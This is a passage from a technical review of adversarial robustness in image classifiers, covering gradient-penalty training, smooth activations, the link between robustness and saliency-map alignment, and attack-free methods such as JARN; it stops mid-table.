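This makes 5 passes, compared with 2 for ordinary training and 8 for PGD-3. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also count 5. Etmann shows that a careful implementation can skip step 5, because step 2 has already computed what it needs. For a network of 50 layers, Etmann's formulas give 99 layer operations for ordinary training, 248 with step 5 and 199 without it. The count with step 5 is 2.5 times that of ordinary training, very close to the ratio of 2.47 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured in practice.

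FGSM training, which uses a one-step attack, takes only 4 passes, so the gradient penalty is slower. It is worth using only if it is more robust, more accurate or more reliable.

### Early gradient penalties

Drucker and Le Cun wanted better accuracy on unseen data, not robustness. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried the idea as a defence, penalising the squared Euclidean length of the gradient. They used three small datasets of digits and letters. Their networks withstood FGSM examples made to fool other networks, often better than FGSM-trained networks did. However, the networks seemed vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients, which an attacker who has the weights can make.

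Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the gradients of all the class scores instead of the gradient of the loss. These gradients form a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row per class and one column per pixel. On CIFAR-10 it has 30,720 entries. The penalty is ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. If m is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score, then to first order an attacker needs a perturbation of Euclidean length at least

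m / (√2 ‖J‖)

to change the label. Jakubovitz and Giryes added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished. They then tested the network with DeepFool, an attack that moves step by step towards the nearest class boundary. On CIFAR-10 the average perturbation it needed rose from 1.21 to 3.42 percent of the image's length, with no loss of clean accuracy.

An exact Jacobian penalty takes one gradient per class, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) estimate the penalty from a single gradient. They draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the C class scores, compute the gradient of v · z, where z is the list of scores, and multiply its squared length by C. On average this gives exactly ‖J‖². Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on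 MNIST (handwritten digits) and about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Hoffman and colleagues report more robustness than adversarial training, but they compared with a very weak version of it. That version trained on FGSM attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their PGD test attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. Ross and Doshi-Velez didn't compare their penalty with PGD training either, and neither did Jakubovitz and Giryes.

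Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, compared a gradient penalty with PGD-7 adversarial training. To avoid double backpropagation, they estimated the slope of the loss by taking a short step along the gradient and dividing the change in the loss by the length of the step. This needs only ordinary backpropagation and was about 50 percent faster on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 test images with four different attacks and counted the most successful attack on each image. At 8/255, PGD-7 training kept 54.0 percent accuracy and the penalty kept 41.3 percent. The penalty had better clean accuracy, 91.0 percent to 83.7, and training took 5.2 hours instead of 12.1. Finlay and Oberman call this competitive, which seems generous for a gap of nearly 13 points in robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 8/255, the correct label was missing from the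 network's top five predictions for 96 percent of attacked images.

There was also a good theoretical reason to distrust small gradients. Multiplying the weights and the constant of the cat classifier by 100 gives z = 400x₁ − 300x₂ − 100 and leaves the boundary between "cat" and "not cat" where it was. At the image (0.6, 0.4), the score is now 20, so the classifier is almost certain and the loss is nearly flat. ‖g‖₁ falls from 3.15 to about 0.0000014, and the linear approximation predicts almost no damage from an attack. Yet the same perturbation as before, which moves the image to (0.55, 0.45), lowers the score to −15, raises the loss to 15 and fools the classifier. Several defences had made gradients small in similar ways and then failed against better attacks. According to Finlay and Oberman, researchers had become suspicious of any method based on small gradients.

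### ImageNet results with a vision transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain L1 penalty with a modern network, Swin-B, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs, following a leading recipe for adversarial training with few changes. They compared this with PGD-3 training from the same starting point. Accuracies are percentages, and the attack is AutoAttack.

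| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.848 |
| PGD-3 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.943 |

At the standard budget of 4/255, a network trained without adversarial examples reached 92 percent of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 training in 63 percent of the time. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than with PGD-3 training, but still 6 points below the ordinary network's. The time saving would look larger against PGD-7.

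Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimized 0.8L + 1.2ε‖g‖₁, which makes the penalty 1.5 times as strong, relative to the loss, as it is in the linear approximation. In effect, they trained against perturbations of size 6/255 to get robustness at 4/255. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48 percent and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2 percent.

They also checked for gradient masking. AutoAttack's random search doesn't use gradients, so flat gradients cannot hinder it. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks caused only another 0.02 percent of images to be misclassified. Adversarial examples made for the PGD-trained network reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did. As the allowed perturbation grew, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero, as expected without gradient masking.

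The results on CIFAR-10 are less impressive. With a ResNet-18 variant and a budget of 8/255, the penalty reached 39.60 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74 percent on clean images, against 42.05 and 69.81 percent for PGD-3 training. That PGD-3 network is a weak baseline, which makes the penalty look better. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM reached 47.8 percent with about the same clean accuracy as the penalty. The comparison is rough because the recipes differ, but 8 points is a large gap, and the penalty also takes one more pass per batch than N-FGSM.

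### Smooth activation functions

According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the penalty worked in 2024 and not before mainly because of the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its input. Older image networks mostly use ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp corner. Vision transformers use GeLU, which follows nearly the same curve but rounds off the corner. SiLU is another smooth version.

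To test this, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned every version for three epochs, including the one with ReLU. They then trained each for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty or with PGD-3. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Clean, penalty | AutoAttack, penalty | Clean, PGD-3 | AutoAttack, PGD-3 |
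|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Smoothing the corner adds 23 points of robust accuracy for the gradient penalty, but only 1 or 2 for adversarial training.

A network with a single neuron shows why the input-gradient penalty is hard to optimise with ReLU. Let its score be v · ReLU(wx + b). The derivative with respect to the input x is vw when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. A tiny change in b alters neither value, so the penalty has zero derivative with respect to b. But a slightly larger change in b can switch the neuron on or off, making the input gradient jump between vw and 0. The penalty's derivative doesn't reflect these jumps, so gradient descent can't take them into account. With GeLU or SiLU, the input gradient changes gradually with b, so gradient descent can use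 the penalty's derivative to adjust b.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for multilayer ReLU networks, where a penalty on the gradient of a score gives no training signal to the biases (the b's). A penalty on the gradient of the loss still gives them some signal through the predicted probabilities. This signal is not entirely helpful, because a network can flatten its loss just by becoming more certain, as the rescaled cat classifier shows.

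Etmann noticed the jumps in 2019 but expected them to do little harm, because averaging over a batch of images smooths them out. The evidence came from a tiny network fitted to a sine curve, and the ResNet-50 experiment is strong evidence against extending it to large networks. Still, the method doesn't always fail with ReLU. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used ReLU networks with a very small attack budget, and Finlay and Oberman got 41.3 percent with ReLU on CIFAR-10. Finlay and Oberman's finite step can cross some of the corners, which may explain why it worked better than the ResNet-50 result would suggest. The 16.94 percent clean accuracy in the table also shows that training itself broke down. A weaker penalty might have left the ReLU network more accurate, so the 23 points apply only to one penalty strength, not to ReLU networks in general.

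*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, in adversarial training, activation functions with low curvature largely prevented robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on test images when training goes on too long. This held for some non-smooth functions too.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse even in smooth networks if the first updates were too large. On ImageNet, the average L1 norm of the input gradient is 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one, so the penalty has to reduce it about a hundredfold, and most of the reduction comes early. The researchers needed an Adam-type optimiser, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They also started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and increased the penalty from zero to full strength over the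 first five epochs. Earlier researchers who used simpler optimisers may have had the same collapse without recognising its cause.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training image, but an attacker can go to the edge of the box. Suppose the loss t brightness levels along the attack direction is

L(t) = 0.5 + 0.01t + 0.05t²

The slope at the image is 0.01, so the penalty is close to zero and the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.58 at t = 8. The true loss there is 3.78, and the probability of the correct label has fallen from 61% to 2%. FGSM training would penalize this high loss because it evaluates the loss at t = 8. The curve that defeated FGSM in the earlier example would incur a heavy gradient penalty because it is steep at the image.

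This probably explains why training with the penalty did not lead to catastrophic overfitting. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with FGSM and a random start, the model collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52 percent accuracy under FGSM but 9.78 percent under PGD-100. The model trained with the gradient penalty did not collapse, and its accuracy under PGD-10 was already 0.8 points higher just before the FGSM model collapsed.

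Finlay and Oberman state the limit precisely. Let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations within the budget, and suppose the network is always right when the loss is below ℓ₀. Then no attack within the budget can succeed if

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ω(ε) < ℓ₀

The penalised objective includes the first two terms but not ω. Finlay and Oberman argue that their finite step also keeps ω small, because it measures the slope over a distance. But nobody can compute ω exactly for a deep network, and their estimates were sometimes too low. For the CIFAR-10 network with 41.3 percent robust accuracy, the estimated bound allowed at most 55.3 percent errors at 8/255, but the attacks caused 58.7 percent.

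Measurements on Swin-B show that the penalty does not fully control how quickly the gradient grows away from the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalised and PGD-trained networks had almost identical average gradient size and curvature at the clean images. Along the straight line from each clean image to an adversarial example, however, both quantities rose faster in the penalised network. Its loss was lower than that of the PGD-trained network very close to the image, but higher further away. For random perturbations within the budget, the penalised network's departure from linearity was on average 2.3 times that of the PGD-trained network, but about 190 times smaller than that of the ordinary network.

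The gap in robust accuracy grew accordingly, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under PGD-100 it kept growing with larger budgets but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. The PGD-3 network was trained for 4/255, so one trained for a smaller budget might have had a larger lead at 1/255 and 2/255.

Penalising the gradient on training images may also fail to keep it small on new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradient norms shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect something similar in Swin-B, where the penalised network matches the PGD-trained one at clean images but is less robust.

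The gradient penalty does not constrain the curvature of the loss, so one remedy is to penalise curvature as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature, and reported that penalising it directly gave robustness on par with adversarial training.

More recent work has extended the theory and tried variants, but leaves it largely unclear how far the ImageNet result generalises. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) credits García Trillos and García Trillos (2022) with an upper bound on adversarial risk that uses the same gradient norm. *DeepDefense* (2025) constrains the gradient's direction, layer by layer, so that the input gradient becomes a multiple of the image. To first order, perturbations perpendicular to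 the image then leave the loss unchanged, but an attacker with a per-pixel budget can still choose other directions, such as sign(g), which is never perpendicular to the gradient g. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids computing input gradients. Its penalty improved robustness on MNIST, but lowered test accuracy by 1 to 2 percent until its settings were tuned.

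Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried measuring the gradient at perturbed images. With random noise, AutoAttack accuracy on Swin-B rose only from 51.66 to 52.04 percent. Penalising the gradient at PGD-3 examples gave 56.49 percent, slightly more than PGD-3 training alone. But that run started from the adversarially trained network and used the multi-step attack that the penalty was meant to replace.

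## Why do robust models have clearer attribution maps?

The gradient penalty limits the size of the input gradient. When a network becomes robust, the gradient's pattern across the pixels also changes, and often starts to look like the picture. An attribution map, or saliency map, displays this pattern by showing how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. In its simplest form, it is the input gradient of the predicted class's score. Some attack-free methods train networks to have clear maps in the hope that robustness will follow. The theory behind these methods supports a weaker claim, that under certain conditions a robust network must have clear maps.

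### Gradients that resemble the image

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plotted the input gradient of the loss for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they showed the object's edges and outlines, with no processing except clipping and rescaling for display. Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training, eight times as large on CIFAR-10. This made images noisier for ordinary networks, but for robust networks it often made them look like a different class.

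Tsipras and colleagues think robust models have clearer maps because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, so it ends up relying on features that people also use. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which one feature agrees with the label 95 percent of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. An ordinary classifier combines the weak features and gets over 99 percent accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95 percent. If image networks work the same way, an ordinary network's map looks like noise because the network uses weak cues from all over the picture. They describe their gradient experiments as exploratory.

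The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. When they altered ImageNet photographs by following the gradient of a smoothed ResNet-50 towards a chosen class, the photographs came to resemble that class. With more noise, which makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, the procedure tended to produce a single object instead of scattered fragments. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports the effect in adversarially trained networks that label every pixel.

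The similarity to human vision is limited. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined 18 networks and found that even the highly robust ones remained very far from human perception.

### Alignment and the distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, expressed the resemblance as a number. Let Ψ be the score of the predicted class and ∇Ψ its input gradient. The alignment at image x is

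α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. This equals ‖x‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the image and its map. Alignment is zero if the two are perpendicular and reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, if the map is a multiple of the image.

Etmann and colleagues measure robustness by ρ(x), the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, it is exactly equal to the alignment:

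1. The score is ⟨w, x⟩, the label depends on its sign, and its gradient is w everywhere.
2. A perturbation δ changes the score by ⟨w, δ⟩. For a given length of δ, this change is at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖, which δ achieves by pointing along w or directly against it.
3. To reach the boundary, the score has to change by |⟨w, x⟩|. The shortest δ that does this has length |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖, which is α(x).

Without its constant, the cat classifier's score is 4x₁ − 3x₂. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the score is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. The weight vector has length 5, so the alignment is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. The nearest point on the boundary, where the score is zero, is (0.408, 0.544), which is also 0.24 from the image.

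Adding a constant b breaks the equality. The distance becomes |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖, but the alignment stays the same because b doesn't affect the gradient. This leaves only an upper bound, ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖. The table gives the values for four classifiers at the same image.

| Score | Alignment | Distance to boundary | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ − 3x₂ | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 | 0.240 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
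| 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.440 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5 | 0.721 | 0.028 | 1.414 |

The classifier 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5 has the highest alignment possible, since its gradient (3, 2) is a multiple of the image. It is also the least robust of the four, and dimming the whole image by 4 percent changes its answer. *DeepDefense* trains the loss gradient to be a multiple of the image. Its argument excludes perturbations like this dimming on the grounds that they mostly strengthen or weaken features already there, but in this example weakening those features is enough to fool the classifier.

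Alignment also depends on how the software encodes pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that changing the first layer's biases can exactly cancel a constant added to every input, leaving predictions and gradients unchanged. Suppose pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. The image (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.1, −0.1), the original cat classifier becomes 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5, and its alignment falls from 0.24 to 0.14, although the distance to the boundary is still 0.04. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

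### The bound for networks

Nobody can readily compute the exact distance to the boundary for a deep network, so Etmann and colleagues use an estimate, the linearised robustness:

ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Ψᵢ(x) − ∇Ψⱼ(x)‖

Here i is the predicted class and j runs over the others. The formula gives the distance to the nearest boundary if every class score kept the slope it has at the image. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so the estimate is exact if the region around the image extends as far as the boundary. It usually doesn't, but the estimates still correlated closely with the distances a C&W attack found on 1,000 test images.

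Now let j be the class that gives the minimum, and let g be the gradient of the gap Ψᵢ − Ψⱼ. (Elsewhere g is the gradient of the loss.) Write α⁺(x) = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖ for the alignment of the image with this gradient. On one flat piece the gap equals ⟨x, g⟩ + β, where β collects the contributions of the network's biases. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives

ρ̃(x) = |⟨x, g⟩ + β| / ‖g‖ ≤ α⁺(x) + C / ‖g‖, where C = |β|

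C is constant only within a linear region, so it varies from image to image. In a ReLU network without biases, C is zero and α⁺ equals the linearised robustness exactly.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship between robustness and alignment on networks trained with a gradient penalty of varying strength. Median alignment rose with median robustness across their ImageNet networks. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images with higher alignment also had higher linearised robustness, but there was no visible correlation within the ImageNet networks.

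Alignment also ignores the sign of ⟨x, ∇Ψ⟩, so a map that looks like a photographic negative of the image counts as aligned. In an ImageNet network that Etmann and colleagues examined, this product, divided by the gradient's length, had a median of about zero, so the map pointed away from the image about as often as towards it.

### Does alignment make a network robust?

Sarkar and colleagues appeal to this bound to support their teacher-guided method. If a network is robust and C/‖g‖ is small, then α⁺ must be large. The bound does not imply that a network with large α⁺ is robust, because it only limits robustness from above.

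The equation behind the bound also gives a floor, ρ̃ ≥ α⁺ − C/‖g‖, but the floor is useful only when the bias term is small. In Etmann and colleagues' least robust ImageNet network, α⁺ made up less than 55 percent of the right-hand side of the bound. At a share of 55 percent, an image's linearised robustness could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the bound. In the most robust network the share was almost 85 percent, which would narrow the range to between 70 and 100 percent. Alignment is therefore a better guide to robustness in networks that are already robust than in the networks a new training method would start from.

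α⁺ also differs from the maps people look at, which usually show the gradient of a single class score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to every class score can change each score's gradient arbitrarily without changing the loss, the predictions or the robustness. Someone could therefore give a fragile network a clear map, or a robust network a meaningless one. This doesn't affect α⁺, because the added function cancels in the difference between two scores.

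The theory also uses Euclidean distance, whereas most robust accuracies in this field are for a per-pixel budget. For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest per-pixel budget that reaches the boundary is |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖₁. At the image (0.6, 0.4), the classifier 3x₁ + 2x₂ has the maximum alignment, 0.721, and withstands changes of up to 2.6 / 5 = 0.52 per pixel. The classifier that uses only x₁ has a lower alignment, 0.6, but withstands changes of up to 0.6 per pixel. So the best-aligned classifier need not be the most robust under a per-pixel budget, even without biases.

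*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) provides the main experimental evidence that clear maps can come with little robustness. They adversarially trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with four budgets and attacked each version with PGD-10. The figures are percentages.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
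|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

All four adversarially trained networks had gradients that visibly matched the image, but the one trained at 1/255 kept only 4.53 percent accuracy at the standard budget, a tenth of what the network trained at 8/255 kept. A network can therefore have clear maps without being strongly robust. The experiment doesn't show that a network with no robustness can have them, because even the one trained at 1/255 kept 34 percent accuracy at 4/255, compared with almost zero for the ordinary network. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye, so a finer measure might have separated the four.

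Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how well the networks located birds in photographs. They counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area. The ordinary network located 60.4 percent of the birds. The network trained with the smallest of three budgets located 77.9 percent, and the one trained with the largest located 69.9 percent. If this is a fair test of a map, the maps got worse as the training budget grew.

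Training for aligned gradients may still make a network more robust in practice, as Ganz and colleagues report. The bound can't show whether it does, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

### Boundary normals

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the map with the normal of the nearest decision boundary, the direction at right angles to it, instead of with the image. In a linear classifier, the gradient always points along this normal. In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the flat piece that contains the image. The real boundary may lie several pieces away at a different angle, in which case the map is normal only to the boundary that the local piece would have if it were extended.

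If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the map differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. Robust networks have smoother gradients, so λ is smaller, although their larger distance to the boundary partly offsets this. In a test on ImageNet photographs, the average difference was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 1.61 for one adversarially trained at 8/255, and 0.41 for one adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget. These numbers probably exaggerate the effect because they aren't scaled by the size of the gradients, which are much smaller in robust networks.

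Wang and colleagues also show that changing how a map is computed can make it clearer without changing the network. In the ordinary ResNet-50, 47 percent of the plain gradient map's total attribution fell inside the box around the object. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image raised this to 55 percent, and averaging it along the path to a nearby adversarial example raised it to 54 percent.

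### Sensitivity to unnatural changes

Boundary normals explain where a robust network's map points, but not why that direction should look like part of a picture. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a reason. Natural images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A small perturbation has a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part that leaves it, which looks like noise. The gradient g splits in the same way, and because the two parts are at right angles,

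‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²

A gradient penalty reduces both g_on, the part of the gradient along the surface of images, and g_off, the part pointing off it. The network needs g_on to tell the classes apart, but all the training images lie on the surface, so losing g_off barely affects how well it classifies them. The remaining gradient points towards other plausible images, so it looks like one.

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. As the strength increased, the networks became steadily less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. At higher strengths, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

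Srinivas and colleagues also compared each network's gradients with the direction in which an image-generating diffusion model would change the picture to make it more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. This fits the early appearance of clear maps in Aggarwal and colleagues' networks. It also means that beyond the peak, more robustness comes with worse maps. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must favour g_on, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

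Their account doesn't imply that alignment guarantees robustness either. It concerns the relative sizes of g_on and g_off, so a network with a large g_on can have a clear map and still react strongly to small changes.

### Sparse maps

Robust networks' maps are also often sparse, with most pixels close to zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms this and finds that the maps change less when someone adds noise to the image. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* traces the sparsity to the per-pixel budget. It analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay on a close relative of the adversarial training objective. It proves that as the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average ‖∇Ψ‖₁ plus a measure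 of complexity. Penalties on an L1 norm tend to push many entries to exactly zero, as in the two-pixel example where the more robust classifier ignored x₂.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks or the standard objective, but experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agree with it. Training with even a small perturbation budget made the gradients sparser and barely reduced clean accuracy. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget did not increase Hoyer sparsity, a measure based on the ratio of a map's L1 norm to its Euclidean length. Yet Srinivas and colleagues found image-like gradients in networks trained that way. A map can therefore resemble the image without being sparse, and training for one property doesn't necessarily produce the other.

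## Can a model become robust by being trained to have clear attribution maps?

Robust networks tend to have clear attribution maps, but Etmann and colleagues' bound doesn't show that clear maps make a network robust. Several groups have tested whether they do by training networks to have clear or stable maps and then attacking them. Most of these networks were more robust than ordinary ones, and some beat adversarial training on a small dataset or under a Euclidean budget. Under the usual per-pixel budgets, adversarial training mostly did much better. In one experiment, a network learned edge-like maps but gained no robustness.

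### JARN and the discriminator

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained a classifier so that its input gradient would pass for a photograph. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks. In those, a generator learns to make fake images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.) In JARN the classifier plays the generator, and its input gradient is the fake image. One update goes like this:

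1. The procedure adds random noise within the budget to the training images x.
2. A forward pass gives the classification loss L, and a backward pass gives its input gradient J.
3. A very small network, the adaptor, converts J into J′, whose values lie in a fixed range as an image's do. It can mix the three colour values of a pixel but can't move anything from one pixel to another, so any shape in J′ was already in J.
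4. The discriminator D looks at x and at J′ and estimates for each the probability that it is a real image.
5. These estimates give a second loss, L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(J′)).
6. The classifier's weights move to reduce L + λL_adv, and the adaptor's to reduce L_adv. The discriminator's weights move to increase L_adv, though on CIFAR-10 only at every twentieth update.

The last term of L_adv is −0.11 if the discriminator gives J′ a probability of 0.1 of being real, and −2.30 if it gives 0.9, so the classifier lowers its loss by making its gradient look more real to the discriminator. Step 6 needs double backpropagation because J is a gradient. Chan and colleagues found that JARN worked about as well when used only for the last quarter of training, so they did that to save time.

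They also prove that L_adv is lowest when J′ is identical to x, and connect this to Etmann and colleagues' bound. The proof is weaker than it sounds because the discriminator only tests whether J′ looks like a training image, not whether it looks like x. A classifier would reach the same minimum if its J′ for every photograph were a different photograph from the training set.

The table gives the original results in percent. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The last column uses PGD-40 for MNIST and PGD-20 for the others.

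| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-20 or PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.7 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | JARN | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.7 | 64.4 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| SVHN | Random noise only | 95.3 | 65.0 | 42.6 | 9.2 |
| SVHN | JARN | 94.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise only | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 7.5 |
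| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | JARN with a one-step attack | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 46.7 |

JARN barely reduced clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. But on CIFAR-10, training on noisy images alone gave about half of JARN's accuracy under PGD-20. JARN's accuracy also kept falling as the attack got longer, from 50.0 percent at 5 steps to 27.6 at 10 and 15.5 at 20. Because extra steps were still lowering accuracy so much, 15.5 percent is probably too high an estimate of its robustness, and AutoAttack is a much harder test. On MNIST, accuracy doesn't fall between 5 and 40 steps, but it is so high for a budget of nearly a third of the brightness range that one would want to test it with an attack that uses no gradients.

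Chan and colleagues conclude from the gradient-penalty row that a gradient's resemblance to an image matters more than its size, but their penalty was probably too weak to show this. Clean accuracy was higher with their penalty than with ordinary training, and Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty was far more effective at the same budget.

Combining JARN with a one-step attack gave slightly higher accuracy under PGD-20 than PGD-7 training did, and took 294 seconds per epoch instead of 704. This variant trains on adversarial examples, so it isn't attack-free. JARN's noise may also account for some of its robustness, since a random start was enough to make Wong and colleagues' one-step training work.

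### Saliency maps in place of the attack

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) keeps the structure of adversarial training but replaces the attack with a saliency map computed in advance. The perturbation is −ε · sign(s), where the saliency map s is the gradient of the correct class's score. This is an FGSM step that lowers that score instead of raising the loss. The exact direction would also depend on the gradient of the score for the attacker's target class, but Mangla and colleagues omit that gradient to save time.

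A map computed in advance would give each image the same perturbation every time, and the network could just learn the shifted images. To avoid this, Mangla and colleagues add noise by moving each pixel in a random direction with probability αᵗ at time t, and against the map otherwise, where α is the tenth root of 0.6. If t counts epochs, 60 percent of the pixels still move randomly after 10 epochs and fewer than 1 percent after 100.

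Some datasets include boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. Mangla and colleagues use these as crude maps, with +1 inside the object and −1 outside. By the end of training, the network is trained on images with objects 8 levels too dark and backgrounds 8 levels too bright. Such maps need no gradients and no teacher. CIFAR-10 has no boxes, so its maps came from separately trained networks, and the most useful ones came from networks that had been adversarially trained.

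The table gives accuracy under PGD-5, in percent. Flower-17 is a small set of flower photographs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 3/255 | Flower-17, 1/255 | Flower-17, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
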